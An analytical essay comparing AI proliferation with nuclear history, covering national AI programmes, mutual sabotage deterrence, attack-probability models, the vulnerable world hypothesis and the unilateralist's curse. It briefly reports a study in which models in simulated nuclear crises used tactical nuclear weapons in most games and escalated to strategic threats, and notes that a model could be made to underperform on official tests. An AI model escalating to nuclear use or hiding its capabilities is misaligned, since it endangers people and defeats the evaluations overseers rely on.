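Many middle powers are investing in their own AI. In 2025, South Korea chose five teams to build national models and, that autumn, announced deals for more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. Switzerland's public universities released an open model, Apertus, the same year. The United Arab Emirates funds the Falcon models and is working with American partners to build one of the world's largest data-centre campuses. India and the European Union subsidise computing for domestic developers.

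These programmes resemble nuclear latency in one way, since a state with chips and trained engineers could later use them for hacking or weapons design. But there is little public evidence that governments intend the programmes as a weapons option, which hedging would require. The governments mostly talk about economic growth, models that work well in their own languages, and independence from foreign suppliers. They also use their models as soon as they have them. A government that trained a model for cyberattack and kept it in reserve would be better evidence of hedging, but outsiders probably couldn't see this.

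Insurance against losing access is a more likely motive. When Washington issued its June order, any foreign hospital or ministry that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back, on 26 June, were American. Allies that doubt their access to American models have a reason to want their own, much as allies that doubt American protection have a reason to want their own nuclear weapons.

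However, these national programmes are incomplete insurance, because most use American-designed chips, whose export the United States also controls. A government can insure itself more cheaply by downloading and keeping a leading Chinese or American open-weight model, which gives it most of the capability without a training programme. Because states can acquire this capability by copying a file, which was never possible with nuclear latency, the number of large national programmes is a poor measure of how many states could misuse AI.

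### The threat of sabotage

Some strategists expect the most powerful states to show restraint because they fear one another. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

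The argument is that the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, might be able to disarm or dominate its rivals, or might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would threaten the rivals' survival, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded. They could spy on it, secretly corrupt its training runs, attack the data centres' computers or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. If each state expects this, none should make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this already describes the situation between the great powers. They recommend making the situation more stable by clarifying which acts would lead to which responses, building data centres away from cities, and allowing some inspection.

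Critics doubt that the threat would work. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states may not be able to tell how close a rival is to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough that needed little computing, or attack because of a false alarm. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that nuclear deterrence responds to a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually, with no obvious moment to strike. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state.

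Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need certainty. Huge data centres are hard to hide, AI companies are easy to spy on, and a state that might be attacked has reason to be careful even if it doesn't know exactly which actions would provoke an attack. They suggest that states should deter one another from attempting to let AI rapidly improve itself with little human involvement.

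That is a reasonable answer to the demand for perfect information, but the suggested threshold may be hard to apply. AI already does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so a rival would have to decide how much automation is too much. Ordinary commercial work would cross a low threshold, and a high one might leave the rival no time to act.

The nuclear record is also a weaker precedent for deterring AI projects than the analogy suggests. Israel and the United States carried out preventive strikes on Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons. China and the United States both have them, so if either bombed the other's data centres, it would risk nuclear war, which makes the threat less credible. Covert sabotage is more believable, but it can't deter a government that doesn't detect it, and a government that does may just protect its projects better.

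There is also little sign that fear of sabotage has slowed anyone. When Trump refused to slow American AI development in September 2026, he cited America's lead over China as a reason to continue. MAIM predicts restraint only near superintelligence, so the lack of restraint now doesn't refute it, but this also makes it hard to test the claim that the standoff already exists. Sabotage would also have to come early, because once a state has trained a model, it can store copies in many places, and destroying the data centre would no longer destroy the model.

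## Which explanations of restraint carry over to AI

The chance that somebody attacks depends on how many actors are able to, as well as on how restrained each of them is. Suppose that *n* actors decide independently, and that each has a probability *p* of attacking in a given year. The chance that they all hold back is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Capable actors | Chance that each attacks in a year | Expected attacks in a year | Chance of at least one |
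|---|---|---|---|
| 33 states | 1 in 100 | 0.33 | 28% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million people | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% |

Each person in the second row is 10,000 times less likely to misuse the technology than each state in the first, yet the overall chance of an attack is more than twice as high. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real value of *p* for either group. When *p* is small, the chance of an attack depends almost entirely on the product *np*, so a technology that reaches a thousand times as many people stays equally dangerous only if each of them is a thousand times less likely to misuse it.

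### What the simple formula leaves out

Real actors influence one another. Suppose the 33 states attacked only in a general war, which broke out in one year out of 100 and drew in all of them. Each state would still have a 1% chance of attacking in any year, but the chance of at least one attack would fall from 28% to 1%. The expected number of attacks would stay at 0.33 a year, because all 33 states would attack in the year of the war. Imitation among individuals would also cluster attacks, though it could increase the total number too.

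Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applies the same formula to a technology with which one person could end civilisation. Sotos counts about 180,000 authors with at least five scientific papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, as a rough guide to how many people might master such a technology. The median time until disaster is about 0.7/(*np*) years, but nobody has measured *p*. With 180,000 people, the median is 39 years if *p* is one in 10 million and 3,900 years if it is one in a billion.

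Sotos adds that the danger is greater if *p* varies around its average. This is right if some actors are more dangerous than others. If one of the 33 states had a 33% chance of attacking and the rest had none, the average would still be 1%, but the chance of an attack would rise from 28% to 33%. Uncertainty about a value that everyone shares has the opposite effect. If all million people have the same chance of attacking, and that chance is equally likely to be two in a million or zero, the chance of an attack falls from 63% to 43%.

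Many attempts also fail. If *s* is the chance that an attempt would succeed against no defence, and *d* is the share of those successes that defences prevent, then

expected successful attacks = *n* × *p* × *s* × (1 − *d*)

If a million people have the means to attack, each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, 10% of attempts would succeed without defences, and defences stop half of those, we would expect 0.05 successful attacks a year, or a 39% chance of at least one in ten years. AI could change all four numbers. It spreads the means to more people, may tempt some of them by making an attack look easy, and helps both attackers and defenders.

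A successful attack is not necessarily a catastrophe. Suppose that the million people in the table acted independently and that every attack they made succeeded, but that society could cope with up to four attacks a year. They would overwhelm it in only about 0.4% of years. If a single attack could cause a catastrophe, by releasing a pathogen that spread around the world, the figure would be 63%.

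Such models can show which assumptions matter most, but attempts to put real numbers into them have not yet produced usable forecasts. Bunn (2006) modelled nuclear terrorism and found that one plausible set of values implied a 29% chance of an attack within ten years. According to BASIC's *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, the example assumed two capable terrorist groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a weapon or its material. That makes six attempts in a decade, and about one in 18 attempts would have to lead to an attack to give the 29% figure. No such attack has happened in the twenty years since, but a ten-year risk of 29% would still leave about a 50% chance of no attack over twenty years. *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk* found that published estimates of the likelihood of nuclear terrorism differ by up to a factor of a billion.

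### If nuclear weapons had been easy to make

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if nuclear bombs had needed no rare material. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In Bostrom's imaginary history, Szilard then realises that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

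Szilard could try to keep his discovery secret, but other physicists would eventually work it out, and he could hardly persuade them to stay silent without telling them why. If a government banned nuclear physics, people would wonder why. After a few cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, but some would remain. Bostrom expects that "nihilists, extortionists, revanchists" and people who were merely curious would go on to destroy many more cities.

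This is an example of what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a few people's actions make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade. The argument assumes that police cannot reliably stop people in advance, that no global authority can solve the problem, and that motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would greatly harm them. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually produce something this dangerous unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

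A technology that does more harm per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive, but Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years if the same team could make a germ that killed billions.

When only a few actors have a dangerous capability, as with nuclear-armed states, a very small apocalyptic residual matters little. If only one in a million leaders would launch a nuclear first strike, the fact that a few leaders could launch one would not be very alarming. The danger from so small a group comes from incentives that would move an ordinary leader, such as the fear that an enemy is about to strike first. Governments can reduce the incentives for states and AI companies to race, but when millions of people have a dangerous capability, governments can't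 negotiate with the few unknown people who would use it.

In a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable to small groups. He had never seen data showing a rising trend in the harm such groups could do with guns, bombs, germs or hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who argued that one person working alone can kill no more people now than 2,000 years ago, and Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, who had found no strong trend either.

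The small-group record mostly supports Hanson, because chemical and biological incidents have become rarer since about 2000. But we couldn't predict a single discovery that broke the trend from a steady trend in past weapons. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that people rarely find dangerous weapons by chance. They use a better understanding of nature to direct their search, so not having stumbled on an easy route to mass destruction is weak evidence that none exists. AI could speed up that search, but Bostrom's story doesn't show that such a route exists. Nielsen calls the rival view, that such a discovery is extremely unlikely, the "Friendly World Hypothesis".

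Nielsen also notes that how dangerous a discovery is depends partly on circumstances people can change. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic, for example, depends on how many people are immune to it. Better vaccines or air filtration could make such a discovery less dangerous. Bostrom supports developing protective technology first, but thinks a general solution would require extremely effective preventive policing and global governance. Hanson objects that Bostrom says almost nothing about the dangers of such powers. The objection is especially strong for AI, because a state would have to monitor what people did at home to stop them from misusing models on their own computers.

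### The unilateralist's curse

A single developer can make a dangerous model available to everyone, and may do so with good intentions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows how a group of well-meaning actors can cause harm when any one of them can act alone.

In their model, each of *N* agents wants to go ahead with a project only if its true value to the world is positive, but each can only estimate that value, with some random error. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as for attackers, except that *p* is now the chance of an honest mistake. In this example, it is about 50% for four agents and 82% for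 ten.

Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all of them kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they pieced together how the bomb worked and published it.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which agents who could act alone become less willing to do so. They could share their evidence or hold a vote. An agent who can't consult the others could ask what the project is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. Under one set of assumptions, an agent should go ahead only if it estimates the project's value at more than 0.54 when there are two agents and more than 1 when there are four. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused recombinant DNA research until they could agree on safety guidelines at a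 conference in Asilomar, California, the following February.

The main objection is that people who defy the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues raise it themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that the harms of weapons technology are widely understood and altruists acting alone are a minor factor there. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that institutions often correct for the problem. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials will probably catch its side effects. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as with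 rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and says future AI combines all three.

Open-weight models fit this description. Publishing them has real benefits for researchers and for countries that don't want to depend on American suppliers, so developers can honestly disagree about whether to do it. Publication is permanent, whereas a developer that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it later. Developers are also not purely altruistic, unlike the actors in the theoretical model. If publishing brings them customers or prestige, *p* is probably higher than honest error alone would make it.

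### Testing the causes of nuclear restraint

The case histories and studies of norms suggest seven main reasons why capable states did not build or use nuclear weapons. The table shows how well each applies to AI.

| Cause of restraint | States | Firms | Small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost and delay | Weak: a state can download a model that is months behind the best | Weak: a model can earn back its cost, and waiting loses money | Weak for hacking; partly holds for biology, where laboratory work is slow |
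| A material that others can control | Partly holds for training, which needs scarce chips; fails for published models | Partly holds, for the same reason | Fails for software; partly holds for synthetic DNA and equipment |
| Visibility | Partly holds: large data centres are easy to see, but their work is not | Partly holds: outsiders can test released models, but rarely unreleased ones | Partly holds for hosted models; fails for a model on a home computer |
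| An identifiable actor to deter | Holds for open attacks; weaker for hacking, which states can deny | Holds if the law is strong enough, since firms have money and customers to lose | Weak: some hide, some live beyond the law's reach and some expect to die |
| Security guarantees | Partly hold: protection reduces one motive for national AI, but not the economic ones | No direct equivalent; a rival's credible promise to wait might serve | Fail: nobody can offer one |
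| Norms | Partly hold for biological weapons; weak for hacking, which many states do | Partly hold, through staff, customers and investors | Restrain most people, but not the few who would attack |
| Little gain | Fails for acquiring AI; holds for most mass-casualty attacks | Fails for building AI; holds for attacks | Fails for theft and extortion; holds for epidemics, with few exceptions |

The explanations that most clearly fail to carry over to AI are those about what kept states from acquiring the means to build a bomb, above all the difficulty of getting fissile material. Computing power is the closest equivalent in AI, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to control it in much the same way, along with model weights and the safeguards on finished models. Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist, explains the limits of the comparison in the Federation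 of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Physics largely determines how much uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, so inspectors can define a dangerous quantity in advance. Nobody can define a dangerous quantity of chips, because what they can produce also depends on data, training methods and design. Chips are also reusable, whereas a fissile core goes into one bomb. *Small models, big threats* (2026) suggests judging models by what they can do instead of by how much computing went into them, but warns that a dishonest developer could make a model do badly on the official tests.

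Chip controls can still slow the arrival of the next dangerous model and limit how many developers build it, but they do little about models that are already public. For biological weapons, synthetic DNA and laboratory equipment may be a better equivalent to fissile material than chips are, because every attacker has to obtain them.

Deterrence carries over best to firms because they have known owners, offices and bank accounts, and because a government can shut down their hosted products, as Washington did with Fable 5. Politics limits this deterrence, since governments want their own companies to win.

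Security guarantees were important for states in real danger, but they worked because an ally lost little else by giving up the bomb, whereas it would lose a great deal by giving up advanced AI. A closer equivalent for AI would be a trade of benefits for restraint, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes one such proposal, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits widely and restrict the supply of chips to states outside the agreement. Such a bargain could matter to a state deciding whether to build its own models, but it would have less to offer a state that can download one.

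Whether norms carry over is harder to judge. Like a nuclear explosion, a biological attack would cross a clear line, if anyone could prove it was deliberate. Hacking has no such line, because states have spied on and sabotaged one another's computers for decades.

Norms may also fail to restrain an AI system that makes its own decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), leading models acted as decision-makers in simulated nuclear crises. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games and escalated to strategic nuclear threats in 76%. Models might behave differently if they controlled real weapons, and no government says it will give them that control. But people learned part of their aversion to nuclear weapons from seeing what happened at Hiroshima, and the study suggests that models don't necessarily acquire that aversion by reading about nuclear weapons.

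The last cause of restraint, little gain, applies to mass-casualty attacks with AI but not to acquiring it. Most states had no strong reason to build a bomb, whereas almost every state, firm and individual has some reason to acquire AI, so the means of attack spread to people who never wanted a weapon. Few of them would gain anything from a mass-casualty attack. This is probably the best reason to expect restraint from most users, and it doesn't depend on inspectors, treaties or chips. But it depends on each person's motives, and with enough users, even a tiny share of exceptions could be many people. It doesn't prevent ransomware and fraud, because the attacker makes money.

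Defence hardly appears in the table because it contributed little to nuclear restraint. Nobody can make a city safe from a nuclear explosion, but developers can make software safer, and governments can detect an outbreak early and treat the sick. Such measures depend on the adaptation buffer, which *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts from the moment a developer tells governments about a dangerous capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that current efforts to make society more resilient are "uneven and largely untested" and that the balance between attack and defence is uncertain. Even so, defence has a major advantage over most of the seven causes because it works against attackers whom nobody has identified.

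### How far to trust the nuclear analogy

Some writers think much of the nuclear record applies to AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls mature nuclear policy "a satisfactory template" for AI arms control. Robichaud, writing in *Asterisk*, is more cautious but draws three lessons. The first is that weak early rules can grow stronger, as nuclear rules did over about three decades. The second is that regulators should find the choke point, which for AI is most likely computing power. The third is that norms matter, because many leaders chose not to pursue nuclear weapons they could have built.

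Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between AI and nuclear weapons outweigh the similarities. Private firms in many countries build AI, the same model can help a chemist or a poisoner, and little can stop a published model from spreading. They accept that governments can restrict computing power, but would put most effort into limiting what states do with AI rather than what AI they have. Their precedents include a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union that restrained dangerous manoeuvres at sea without limiting the ships, and a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking.

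They somewhat overstate one contrast by treating reprocessing as having no peaceful purpose. Japan's civilian reprocessing is a counterexample. Nuclear technology is therefore less clearly divided into peaceful and military parts than they suggest, though far more clearly than AI is. Their remedy is also incomplete, because an agreement on behaviour can restrain the governments that sign it, but can restrain companies only indirectly and criminal gangs not at all.

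Iskander Rehman, in a November 2025 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, stresses how hard it would be to know when a rival had built superintelligence. In 1949, American aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, and some officials in Washington still didn't believe it. AI leaves no such traces, and Rehman expects its effects to spread slowly, as those of electricity did. Panda thinks AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment". If they are right, governments may not get a shock like those that helped to produce the nuclear taboo and later strengthened inspections. Rehman still finds Cold War thinking about deterrence and escalation useful, because no other body of strategic theory deals with such problems as fully.

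Hatz reviewed 43 works that use the nuclear analogy and found that many don't need AI and nuclear technology to be closely alike. They borrow concepts, look for policies that failed, or use the bold proposals of the 1940s to argue that governments could again consider drastic measures. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, is a cautionary example. The Soviet Union rejected it, at least partly because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead, and China might see a plan to freeze the current distribution of AI chips the same way. Hatz also reports that all such arguments have a basic weakness, because there has been only one nuclear age.

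This is a good reason to study nuclear history, but not to expect the same result. Robichaud warns that the analogy can quickly break down, and his first two lessons are weaker now than when he wrote. Nuclear rules had about thirty years to mature, while published models now follow the leading ones within months. Computing power is a choke point for developers building the most capable model, but much less so for people using last year's. His lesson about norms holds up better for firms and governments, which are few enough to watch and persuade.

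Robichaud concludes that "the possible is not inevitable." That is also true of the next leading AI model while only a few companies can build it. Once one of them publishes it, safety depends on what its users want and how well everyone else can defend themselves.
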